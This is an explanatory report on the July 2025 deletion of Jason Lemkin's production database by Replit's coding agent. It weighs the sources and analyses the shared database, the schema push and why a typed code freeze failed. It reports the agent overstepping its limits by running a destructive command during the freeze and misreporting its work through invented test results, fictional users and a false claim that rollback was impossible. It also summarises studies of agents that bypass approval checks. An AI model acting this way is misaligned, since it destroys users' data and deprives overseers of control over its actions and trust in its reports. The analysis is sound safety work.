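# The Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025

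## The project, the deletion and the public record

On the night of 17 to 18 July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted the production database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building by typing requests in ordinary English. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. When he found the database empty, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data and wrongly added that the data could not be recovered. He tried the platform's restore function anyway, and it worked. His posts about the deletion on X drew wide press coverage. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced changes to the product.

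### The platform, the user and the terms

Replit is a company in Foster City, California, founded in 2016. Its browser-based product combines a code editor, an agent that writes code, a database and hosting for the finished app, which developers would otherwise get from several suppliers. In July 2025 the company's website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding", a slogan that TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quoted alongside the news of the deletion.

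Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the code a model writes, often without reading it. *Vibe coding*, Replit's guide for customers, compares the user to a product lead, who sets the goal, gives feedback and decides what ships, while the agent does the rest. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands, deciding each next step from the results. Because it runs commands, its mistakes can change a working system, whereas a chatbot's mistakes would only leave bad code on the screen.

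Most business apps keep their information in a database. The production database holds the live data of a published app. A development database is a separate one for building and testing, so losing it harms no live user. A database's schema is its structure, including its tables, columns and their types. A migration changes the schema of a database that already holds data. To reach a database, a person or program needs a credential, which is a password, token or connection string that lets its holder act on the system.

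A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a system. Software firms declare one before events such as a launch or a holiday, and can enforce it by withdrawing the permissions needed to make changes. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction typed to the agent. Rollback means returning a project or its database to a checkpoint, which is an earlier saved state.

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who build and sell software as a service (software that customers rent by subscription), and he invests in young companies through the SaaStr Fund in Palo Alto. *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, a promotional customer story, adds that he has founded two companies and sold the last of them to Adobe. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a post on a security vendor's blog that goes through Lemkin's posts day by day, describes him as a self-admitted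 non-coder who tested the app by clicking around in it and corrected it only by prompts. Fortune was wrong to open its report with "a software engineer's experiment", and TechSpot was wrong to call him a developer in its headline, *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*. The error matters because a developer might have read the code and seen the danger.

He was familiar with the norms of software development, though. In a post after the deletion, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, he recalled that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database.

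### From 10 to 20 July

Lemkin numbered his days of vibe coding. TechTarget dates day 4 to 13 July and day 8 to 17 July, so day 1 was 10 July, which is also when Rebholz's account begins. In his first posts, Lemkin said he aimed to have a working app within 30 days.

In a blog post of 12 July, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future But Roll Your Own That's More Complicated*, Lemkin wrote that he had built a rough imitation of an existing AI product in a few hours, for practice, and had then started a second project "for real", something that businesses would pay for. This second project appears to be the app whose database the agent later deleted. Publishing an app with one click gave him a "pure dopamine hit". But after two and a half days and $200, he estimated that he was 5 to 10 per cent of the way to a commercial product, and he doubted that anybody without engineers could replace an established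 business application.

Lemkin counted $607.70 in extra charges for three and a half days of building. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* reports about the same sum over "about a week", as well as $200 for a single day and a pace of roughly $8,000 a month. The charges did not put Lemkin off at the time. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* cites posts in which he described the tool as more addictive than any video game he had played.

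Trouble began on 13 July, four days before the deletion. The app stopped working, Lemkin kept repairing the same faults, and the agent had begun to fill the database with invented people. According to Rebholz, Lemkin complained that day that the agent was overwriting the app's database "without asking". On 15 July he started to isolate each day's changes to lock in what worked. On 16 July, day 7, he caught the agent presenting made-up test results. In the first of its confessions, it called itself "lazy and deceptive".

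Day 8, 17 July, started badly. Lemkin wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", and he found more untruths in an apology email he had it write. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) nevertheless reports that he ended the day in fair spirits, pleased with the agent as a writer and as a partner for trying out ideas. His post the next morning, headed "Vibe Coding Day 9" and dated 18 July, also describes progress. It says that by the end of "yesterday" he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better, and that the agent then deleted the production database.

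That post mostly settles whether the deletion happened on day 8 or day 9. Lemkin assigned it to day 8. Tom's Hardware dates the discovery to day 9, and Rebholz writes that Lemkin worked past midnight before he saw that the database was empty. The command therefore ran late on 17 July or early on 18 July. Neither Lemkin nor Replit seems to have published the exact time.

The start of the freeze is harder to date. Lemkin reports that a freeze was in force when the agent deleted the data, but also that he had spent a day rewriting core pages with the agent, so the freeze must have begun, or begun again, after that work. In the same post he complains of the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes", in the plural. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin posted neither his precise prompts nor the full sequence of events. The public therefore has no record of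 what he asked the agent to do between the last permitted change and the destructive command, a period of perhaps hours.

The first sign of the loss was a message from the agent. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes its opening, "The system worked when you last logged in", before the message described the altered state of the database. Lemkin then asked whether the agent had deleted the whole database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent said yes and listed the instructions it had broken. In further messages, it ruled out a rollback. Lemkin's post reporting that the rollback had worked after all is also dated 18 July in LatestLY's reproduction, so the data were probably gone for less than a day.

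Replit contacted Lemkin before it commented publicly. Masad later wrote that he had contacted Lemkin "on Friday morning", which would be 18 July, the day of the posts. He made his public statement on X on Sunday, 20 July. Gil dates it to Monday, but the date X displays can vary with the reader's time zone. Masad promised a refund, separate development and production databases and several other changes, and wrote that the company would hold a post-mortem. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

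Press accounts of his attitude to Replit after that point conflict, mainly because he changed his mind. TechSpot quotes him as saying he would never trust Replit again, and Tom's Hardware concluded that he would not use it for further projects. By 22 July he had announced that he was staying with Replit. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, a later account from a workshop he gave, lists several more apps that he and his small team later built, with the main SaaStr.ai site entirely on Replit.

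### What the deletion destroyed

The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,196 records of companies. SaaStr gives both figures in its own account, and nearly every news report repeats them, exactly or in round numbers. They all come from one message in which the agent listed the damage it had done, including the plus sign in "1,196+ companies". The data were already gone when the agent wrote that message, so the figures cannot come from a fresh count of the live records. They presumably come from earlier output in the conversation or from the project's files. SaaStr repeated the numbers after the data had been recovered, which lends them some support, but no independent count appears to exist. It is also unclear whether the 1,206 executives included any of the people the agent had invented since 13 July. Many reports also mention 4,000 fictional users that the agent created,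 but its list of deleted records does not include them.

Some outlets reported the loss of the app's code instead of its database. NDTV wrote that the tool had deleted an "entire code base", and Gil's headline says "codebase" although the article says "database". Lemkin and Masad both referred to the database, in Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply. Nothing in either man's statements suggests that the app's code disappeared, so "codebase" is best treated as a mistake that spread between headlines.

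The widely repeated phrase "months of work" comes from the agent. In Fortune's version, it said, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", and LatestLY repeated the claim as fact in its opening paragraph. The project was eight days old at the time. SaaStr gives nine days and more than 100 hours, and the later workshop retelling gives "a month", perhaps because Lemkin kept working on the app after the restoration. The phrase could be partly accurate if it includes the work of collecting the data. The same retelling describes the app as a matchmaking service for founders and senior managers that would draw on SaaStr's "extensive" existing database, which may well have taken months or years to compile. But if the records came from that database, SaaStr presumably still had the originals, and the loss would have been smaller than the agent's words imply. The published accounts do not establish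 how the records got into the app.

The deleted database was a production database in the technical sense, because the app ran on it, it held the records that made the app useful, and there was no separate copy for experiments. Lemkin and Masad both called it "production", though The Stack found the word rather grand for what it took to be a quickly made pet project, built to see what Replit could do. The accounts don't establish whether anyone outside SaaStr depended on the app. SaaStr calls it "an app we were working to build", and the workshop retelling judges it "unsuitable for production even if it had worked" because of its weak security. The retelling also says the app collected extensive user data, so outsiders may have entered something into it, but no account names a customer who lost access or a sale that fell through. On this evidence, the agent wiped the working data of an unfinished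 product. Reports of a company losing its live business database overstate the harm but not what the agent was able to do, since the same command in the same arrangement would have emptied the database of an app with ten thousand customers.

Two accounts go further and describe the loss as permanent. CPO Magazine describes the agent as "irrevocably deleting" all of the user's work. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives "permanent data loss" as the reason for classing the event as an incident. The entry labels that explanation as AI-generated. By Lemkin's own account, both are wrong, because he posted that the rollback had worked.

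### Who vouches for what

Almost everything known about the case comes from two men and a program, and their statements deserve different degrees of trust.

Masad's statements are the strongest evidence, because he made them against his company's interest and with access to its systems. He confirmed that the Replit agent, working in development, "deleted data from the production database", and said this should never have been possible. He also confirmed that backups existed and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. He wrote that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and that the company had heard the complaints about code freezes "loud and clear". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit later confirmed the data was restored from a backup. The company attributed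 the agent's claim of irreversible loss to "hallucination", the usual word for fluent but false output from a language model. Masad's public statement does not include the number of records, the wording of Lemkin's instructions or any reason for the agent's action.

Lemkin's posts and screenshots are the only public evidence for the text of the freeze, the repeated warnings (eleven, by SaaStr's count) and the agent's statements before and after the deletion. TechTarget cautiously described "what appeared to be screenshots". There is little reason to suspect forgery, because Replit could compare the images with its own logs, and its chief executive responded with an apology and a refund. A more realistic concern is that the screenshots are selective, since Lemkin chose which exchanges to show, and did so in the middle of a bad night.

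Lemkin's interests could bias his account in either direction. SaaStr depends on the attention of people who run software companies, and The Stack openly wondered whether he was "trolling for engagement". He also later became one of Replit's showcase customers, which would give him a motive to be kind to the company. Masad independently confirmed the central fact, but these interests are a reason to treat the details of the story with care. Lemkin's memory is another reason. In the workshop retelling, he gives what he calls "the exact message" from the agent, beginning with the expletive "JFC". The July reports quote the agent differently and without that opening. Lemkin himself used "JFC" that month, in his post about the successful rollback. Later versions of the story evidently mix his words with the agent's, so the quotations from July 2025 are the ones to rely on.

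Lemkin added to the confusion a few days after the event, when he told Fortune that with hindsight he would not have relied on the AI "when it told me it deleted the database"; he would have challenged the claim and found that it was wrong. He most likely meant the claim that the data were beyond recovery. Taken literally, the remark puts the deletion itself in doubt, but Masad confirmed that the deletion happened.

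Some details rest on the agent's word alone. In answer to Lemkin's questions after the event, it said that it "panicked", that an apparently empty database set it off, that it destroyed months of work, and that the disaster merited 95 points out of 100. The count of lost records also comes from the agent, as does the name of the command that did the damage, which it gave in its confession. Some of this may be accurate, but the agent had spent a week inventing people and test results, and it was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. Here, "false reports" means untrue statements by the agent about its work or the system. The term leaves open how they came about, whereas "lie", the word that Lemkin and most headlines used, supposes an intention to deceive. Lemkin often put "lie" in quotation marks.

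Most of the press articles embed the same few posts and quote the same screenshots, so ten articles that give the figure of 1,206 executives don't confirm it independently. Fortune adds new comments from Lemkin, and TechTarget adds the opinions of analysts and engineers, none of whom had seen the system's logs.

A post-mortem, a written account of a failure with its timeline, causes and repairs, could have filled many of the gaps. Software firms often publish one after a serious outage. Gil quotes Masad's promise that Replit would "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened", but Masad did not promise to publish it, and no published version has come to light. The company did publish *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which presents new features, including checkpoints and separate databases. A press interview may give more of the company's side, though it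 could not replace a log of the commands the agent ran. Briefly's *Replit CEO* summarizes an article billed as an exclusive on what really happened. The digest plays the incident down as "not catastrophic" and treats it as a warning against overestimating such tools.

Replit's statement also leaves out which language model the agent was using. Of the publications that covered the incident, only The Stack named any models. It reported that Lemkin used a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the AI company Anthropic, but gave no basis for this. The claim is plausible, since both models were new and popular for coding in the summer of 2025. Even if it is right, it is still unknown which of the two issued the command and what instructions Replit gave them.

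### How the incident databases record the case

Researchers and policymakers who learn of the case secondhand often do so through catalogues of AI failures, whose editors have had to decide how much of the story to accept. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that groups press reports by event, lists it as *Incident 1152*, dated 18 July 2025. The entry is worded cautiously, with "reportedly" in the title and in every sentence of the description. The editor mentions that the false claim about rollback delayed the recovery, which implies that there was one. The five press reports supporting the entry draw on the same posts.

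The entry's list of victims is less careful. Besides SaaStr and Lemkin, it names "end users of the SaaStr database" and "developers using Replit in production environments". The whole list is labelled "alleged", but no report documents harm to either of these two groups. An automated classification places the event under lack of capability or robustness and marks it as unintentional. The entry also collects headlines about lying and cover-ups, but the classification is arguably the sounder judgement, because the only evidence of intent is the agent's own confessions.

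The Agent Incident Registry is a newer and narrower catalogue, limited to systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026 and open with the Replit deletion, case AIR-2025-0061. They use it to distinguish realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where researchers only showed that something could go wrong. Their example of demonstrated capability is a crafted email with which researchers made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data in June 2025, without documented harm to any customer. The Replit case, they write, "caused real data loss". It also fits their definition of a safety failure, an event that no attacker triggered. The catalogue has 92 safety failures, 87 of which involved realised harm.

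"Real data loss" is a fair description only of the hours before the rollback. The registry's standard of evidence is also lower than a reader might assume. To admit a case, its curators need at least one web page that they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. If the original source is out of reach, they accept a secondary report at medium confidence. Kumar and colleagues state that these rules establish a link to a source, not independent proof. For the Replit deletion, the articles all trace back to Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's post.

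## How a command run during development reached live data

The agent was building the app in an environment already connected to the live database, so it could reach the records without breaking into anything. In July 2025, Replit apps had no separate database for building and testing.

### One connection string, one database

An app finds its database through a connection string, a line of text containing the database server's address, the database's name, a user name and a password. Developers usually keep this line out of the code and store it as an environment variable, a named setting that a computer passes to the programs it starts. In the sample code in Replit's documentation, the app looks up a variable called DATABASE_URL and connects to whatever database it specifies. The same code can therefore run against test data or live data, depending only on the variable's value, and mix-ups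 are easy to miss. According to Replit's guide for owners of older apps, someone who copied an existing app could end up with a copy that still used the original app's database.

Replit's agent worked in the workspace, where a user builds an app and previews it before publishing. Programs that the agent started there could use the workspace's connection string, so the agent could send commands to the database without anyone typing a password. Those commands went to the database behind the published app, rather than to a development database as in a conventional set-up. Replit acknowledged this when it introduced separate databases, in an announcement partly reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, which carries its opening. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* likewise reports that preview, testing and production shared one database at the time of the deletion.

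Some customers had already noticed that development and live data shared a database. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a newcomer reported that users who signed up in the development environment appeared in the live data. Another member replied that Replit did not directly allow the two to be separated, and suggested either dividing the database into two named areas or renting a second one from Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, and connecting the published app to that. Someone who tried to follow this advice reported that the agent had "big issues" with the set-up. In a later thread, *Development Database?*, a customer asked why that label had appeared above real users' data. Another member said they felt nervous whenever the agent pushed changes to a database containing live data.

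Lemkin had not realised how his app's databases were set up. In its list of what went wrong, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team never thought the preview and development databases would be "the same single database". Lemkin knew not to touch a production database, but on this platform the agent did so every time it changed a table. He had also seen the agent overwrite the app's data on 13 July, which could have prompted him to ask where the data were stored.

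A connection string also determines what its holder may do, because the database grants rights to the user named in it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured the damage from agents' mistakes in nine database systems. In most of these systems, the login in the vendor's beginner instructions is a superuser, an account with unlimited rights. For PostgreSQL, the system Replit uses, a login restricted as the vendor advises lets an app read and change rows but not drop (delete) tables.

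Replit does not seem to have published which rights its agent's login had, but an agent that creates and alters tables as part of its job needs more rights than a restricted login gives. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, a post for a company that sells database controls, argues that the agent could drop the tables because the connection string in its environment allowed it. A restricted login would have blocked that command, but the agent could still have deleted all the rows. In trials with small models, Kaya and colleagues found that such a login barely changed the loss of original rows on PostgreSQL. Restricting the login is therefore a weaker protection than keeping the agent away from live data. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how to reconstruct losses caused by AI, treats access as the decisive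 issue, on the grounds that nothing technical enforces the limits on an agent's work if it can reach production data from a development workflow.

### The command in the screenshots

In the confession that Lemkin posted, the agent said, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission", as quoted by heise online. TechIssuesToday and Tianzhou give the same command. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces a list in which the agent said it saw database queries (requests for data) return nothing, then ran a destructive command without asking. The agent also told Lemkin that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, the agent had assumed that the push would be safe.

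Only the agent's account connects this command with the damage, but that account matches what a schema push can do. At least one retelling, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), gives a different command, DROP DATABASE, which removes an entire database at once. The screenshots are the better source, since the paper labels its sequence as a reconstruction from public reports.

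The agent's order of events is harder to accept, because it said the database looked empty before it ran the command it said had emptied it. If the tables were already empty, something else had removed the data, and the command destroyed nothing of value. If they were full, the queries must have returned nothing for another reason, such as a fault in the code that Lemkin and the agent had rewritten that day, and the agent mistook a bug for missing data. Masad's confirmation that the agent deleted the data is compatible with both versions, since the agent could also have sent an earlier destructive command. Only the database's own log could show which version is correct.

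Tianzhou puts the push at 4:26 AM but gives neither a time zone nor a source for the time. If the time is in UTC, which servers often use, the command ran at 9:26 PM on 17 July in California. That would fit Lemkin's account, which puts the deletion on day 8. According to heise online, Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4 by then because of cost and performance. If so, Sonnet 4 issued the command.

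### What a schema push does

In a JavaScript project, "npm run db:push" runs a longer command that the project's settings file links to the name "db:push". The words themselves contain no instruction to delete anything. In documentation hosted by Mintlify, the name is linked to "drizzle-kit push" for projects that use Drizzle, a library for describing database tables in code. The published accounts do not show the settings file of Lemkin's app, but Drizzle is a reasonable guess because Replit later used it for its own automated migrations, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*.

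The schema file lists the tables and columns the app expects. A push compares this file with the database and changes the database to match. It skips the migration files, which let a person review each change before applying it. The documentation therefore recommends pushes only for development, where speed matters and the data are disposable, and migrations for production. In July 2025, Replit's users could follow that advice only by setting up a second database themselves. Without one, an agent that chose the correct command for development was also applying unreviewed changes to production.

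As a hypothetical example of how a push can destroy data, suppose a database has a table called "executives" with 1,206 rows. While reorganising the app, an agent accidentally leaves this table out of the schema file and then runs a push. The tool drops the table and all its rows because the table is not in the file. The agent notices the mistake, puts the table's description back and pushes again. The tool now creates a table with the right name and columns but no rows, because a schema file describes structure and contains no data.

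| Hypothetical step | One shared database | Separate databases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 1,206 live rows | 20 test rows in development; 1,206 live rows in production |
| Push with the table missing from the file | The table and all 1,206 live rows disappear | The development table and its 20 test rows disappear; production is unchanged |
| Push after the agent restores the description | An empty table; the published app finds no executives | An empty development table; production still has 1,206 rows |

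The last row of the shared case resembles what the agent told Lemkin about empty tables replacing the old ones. But the example shows only one way a push could have produced that result, and nobody has published the schema file from the night of the deletion. Some tools of this kind warn before deleting data and let the caller suppress the warning. No published account mentions a warning in this incident.

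SaaStr claims that separate databases would have prevented the loss entirely, but that depends on where Lemkin would have put the records. heise online reports that he called the project a demo app, though one with real data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that, under the arrangement Replit introduced after the incident, an app starts with a clean production database. If Lemkin had put the executives' records in the development database and not yet moved them to production, the agent could still have deleted them.

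### The unit test of 20 July

Restoring the data did not remove the danger, because the app still had only one database. On 20 July, Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A unit test is a short automated check that one piece of code works, and developers run them many times a day.

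Tests can destroy data because many need a known starting point. A test of a search function, for instance, might delete everything in a table, insert three invented people, check that the search finds the right one, and clear the table again. This is harmless in a temporary database, but in one shared with the live application it erases real customer records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) later used a test suite connected to live data as the hazard in a controlled replication of the incident.

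The Register does not specify whether Lemkin got his answer from Replit's staff or from the agent. If it came from the agent, it is no more trustworthy than the agent's claim about rollback. The platform's design still supports the answer, because with a single database, Replit could promise that a test was harmless only by checking what it did to the data. This hazard is particularly awkward for a user who cannot read code. Running a test changes no code, so a request to run one can seem compatible with a code freeze even when the test would wipe the database.

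### Why Replit gave each app one database

A single database made Replit easier for its intended customers. In a post promoting its database editor, Replit told them that it handled all the setup and management and that they could build an app without knowing how to code. When the agent added a table to the shared database, the published app could use it without the user copying or synchronising anything. Thom acknowledges that sharing made changes simpler but created risks when users deployed their apps. Some people missed the shared database after Replit separated development from production. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a customer accepts the reasons for the separation but finds two databases "a little annoying" while an app is changing quickly.

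The annoyance arises because, with two databases, each change of structure has to reach a second set of tables that already contains live data. For example, Kaya and colleagues asked their agents to add a required currency field to a table of orders. An empty development table accepts the new field at once, but in production thousands of existing orders may have no currency recorded, and somebody has to decide what to enter for them before the database will accept the change. A developer writes a migration that fills in the values and tests it on a copy, but a beginner may not know that a decision is needed and would have trouble judging the agent's solution.

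Professional teams accept this extra work because they expect mistakes during development. The documentation of plyr, a software project, lists four databases, one each for development, staging (a rehearsal of the live system), production and automated tests. Each has its own connection, and they share no configuration, so a bad command run in development cannot reach the users' records.

Three of plyr's four databases run on Neon, the same service Replit used, so the technology for separating development and production databases was available. Replit lacked a safe way to carry changes from one database to the other for customers who could not check a migration themselves. Lemkin did not think this excused the delay. According to The Register, he wrote on 19 July that Replit had to separate preview, staging and production cleanly. He pointed out that the company was taking in more than $100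 million a year and asked for better guardrails "even if it's hard".

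## Why the instruction to freeze did not stop the agent

Nothing technical prevented the agent from changing the live data, so Lemkin depended on the agent to follow his freeze. When a software firm enforces a freeze by withdrawing permissions, the database rejects any command that would change it, even if the sender forgot the freeze, misunderstood it or considered the case an exception.

No such check enforced Lemkin's freeze. His instruction was part of the text the model used to work out its next step, along with his other requests, the project's code and the output of earlier commands. The freeze and the task could both influence which command the model produced, but the database received only that command, with no information about a freeze.

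Permissions can enforce a freeze only if the agent cannot change them. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told agents to deploy software to production, which required an approval token that the release manager had not issued. An agent could still complete the task by creating the token itself or disabling the check. Similarly, removing write permission from Replit's agent would have achieved little if the agent also had a credential that let it restore that permission.

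Even a user who cannot read code can avoid this problem by keeping valuable data out of the agent's reach. According to SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*, the company later did this by leaving more than ten years of articles in WordPress, a conventional publishing system, because it could not trust the agent with them, and experimenting on a separate site.

### What Lemkin told the agent

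Tom's Hardware quotes the rule in force at the time of the deletion as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The wording comes from the agent's own list of the instructions it had broken. The rule left the agent to judge what counted as a change or as permission. If Lemkin had typed the rule and later asked the agent to find out why a page was empty, the agent could have read that request as permission to repair the page. Without his prompts, nobody can tell whether he gave it a task that conflicted with the freeze.

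Lemkin's eleven warnings to the agent were probably about inventing data rather than the freeze. The Register reports that in a LinkedIn video he described several of the agent's errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people, and then said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". In that order, "this" seems to mean inventing data. *Bad vibes* (2025), Jikguard's repost of a ZDNET article, instead describes the warnings in capitals as forbidding changes to production code or data. The Register's version is closer to Lemkin's own words, so the warnings are weak evidence that he repeated the freeze eleven times. They are better evidence that repeating an instruction in capitals did not work on this agent, whatever the instruction was.

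The agent had also disobeyed Lemkin before the deletion. On day 7 it apologised for doing what he had "explicitly" told it not to do, according to Gil's article for Gizmodo.

On 20 July, with the data restored, Lemkin tried again to freeze the code. He posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit" and added that the agent violated the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He wrote that it happened in their very first talk of the day. This is evidence against the idea that a freeze fails only when hours of work have followed the instruction, although Replit may have carried over the previous day's conversation. The Register's account does not include what the agent changed this time.

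Masad's reply supports Lemkin's conclusion about Replit. Masad named no existing setting that would enforce a freeze, and wrote that the company was working on a "planning/chat-only mode". The Stack describes ignored freezes as a general complaint among users, including Lemkin. Lemkin's claim about "apps like Replit" is broader than his evidence, which came from one product. Some coding agents for professional developers can ask for approval before they act, and researchers have to turn these prompts off to study what the agents do unsupervised.

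### Where a standing instruction can lose out

A coding agent works in a loop. A program around the model, often called a harness, assembles a text for the model to read. The model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. A typed instruction to freeze can fail at several points in this loop.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may have to drop or summarise old messages when it assembles that text, and the instruction to freeze can be lost. The instruction can also remain in the text and have no effect. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) documents cases in which a constraint set by the user was missing from a model's later output, and distinguishes between a constraint that the model never took up and one that a later request displaced. In Lemkin's case, the agent quoted his rule after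 the deletion, which suggests that the text was still available to it.

The model then chooses an action, and obeying the freeze can conflict with finishing the task. Developers deliberately encourage agents to finish what they start. OpenAI's prompting guide, as Lee and colleagues quote it, includes the instruction to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". To measure how such encouragement affects rule-breaking, Lee and colleagues gave agents three tasks that could not be completed without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by clearing records under a legal hold. When the researchers added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and sent a reminder whenever it tried to stop, the share of runs with violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models.

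Those rules were in documents, whereas Lemkin typed his to the agent. Replit has also not published how strongly its own instructions pushed the agent to finish. The experiment still identifies a plausible source of pressure. Many models are trained to rank a user's instructions above the contents of documents, but that ranking cannot settle a conflict when the task and the freeze come from the same user.

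The agent must also recognise that the freeze covers the action it is considering. If Lemkin's agent assumed that the schema push was safe, as it later claimed, it may have seen no conflict with the freeze, because it did not regard the command as the kind of change Lemkin meant. In other cases, an agent sees the conflict and finds an exception. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations where completing a task meant breaking a workplace rule. In one run, the agent noted that an emergency option was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and then used it for something else.

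In that experiment, agents that broke the rule had usually seen it first. When the rule was in an internal document and the harness pushed for completion, 98.3% of violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A second model reviewed 98 of those violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal.

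After the model chooses an action, the harness carries it out. A permission check would stop a forbidden command at this point. The result then starts another round, in which an error message or an empty table can give the agent a new reason to repair something. The agent therefore has to obey the freeze at every action, and a single failure is enough to lose the data.

### The lack of a mode for discussion

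On Replit in July 2025, Lemkin could not talk to the agent without also giving it the chance to act. If he asked a question such as "Why does this page show no executives?", the agent could answer it or start changing things. Talking to the agent was a large part of how he worked, because he valued it as a partner for trying out ideas and because someone who cannot read code has few other ways to check the state of an app.

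A discussion mode can remove that risk if the harness withholds the tools for editing files and running commands. The model may still propose a schema push, but it cannot run one. The user can then ask questions throughout a freeze without relying on the model's interpretation of "change". Without such a mode, Lemkin could keep the freeze safe only by not talking to the agent. The agent violated the freeze in the first exchange of the day on 20 July, as one would expect when it could edit files and run commands in every conversation.

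### A small failure rate over many actions

An agent can follow an instruction nearly all the time and still be unsafe to leave near valuable data. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent obeys a freeze in 99.5% of its actions, and that each action is independent of the others. The chance that it completes 300 actions without a violation is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 22%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

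1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

If the agent obeys in 99.9% of its actions, the chance that it breaks the freeze at least once in 300 actions falls to 26%. For the chance to be below 1%, the agent could break the freeze no more than about once in 30,000 actions. The median run in Unfinished-Bench took 22 tool calls, or 41 when the harness pushed for completion, so an agent would reach 300 actions in about seven to fourteen such tasks. If the freeze were enforced, an agent that obeys in 99.5% of its actions would attempt an average of 1.5 forbidden actions in 300, and each attempt would end in an error message.

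The 99.5% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Many actions, such as reading a file, cannot violate a freeze. For those that can, earlier actions affect later ones. An agent that has misread the freeze once will probably misread it again, because the misreading is now part of the text it works from.

Agents also tend to break instructions after they run into trouble. SaaStr's later advice to vibe coders describes a pattern in which the agent fails to fix a bug twice and, on the third request, starts deleting things and making up test results. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke the constraints in their standing instructions more often under pressure from a competing value and, much less consistently, as they took more steps. But behaviour can change quickly. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of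 57 long coding sessions, models could drift from their usual manner by the earliest point measured. That benchmark concerns an assistant's style and persona, so it supports the point about timing only by analogy.

Clustering can greatly change the chance that a session contains a violation. Suppose that in 95% of sessions the agent never breaks the freeze, and that in the other 5% it breaks the freeze in one action out of ten. The agent still obeys in 99.5% of actions on average, but the chance of at least one violation in a session of 300 actions is about 5%, because the violations all fall in the bad sessions, at roughly 30 each. This lower figure is less reassuring for a user in Lemkin's position, because once an agent has ignored one freeze, the user has good reason to think that this is a bad session and that the next typed freeze is likely to fail too. Lemkin had several signs of this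 before 17 July.

### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents do more than their user authorised when nobody is trying to trick them. It cites the Replit deletion as one of the events that prompted its benchmark generator, OVEREAGER-GEN. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary request that it can fulfil without overstepping, along with something nearby that might tempt it to do more. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

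The researchers ran 500 scenarios on 15 combinations of four agent products and six models, for about 7,500 runs. They used a fixed set of rules, rather than another model, to judge whether the agent had overstepped. They switched off the prompts that normally ask a person to confirm an action, so the results describe agents working alone. On average, agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs.

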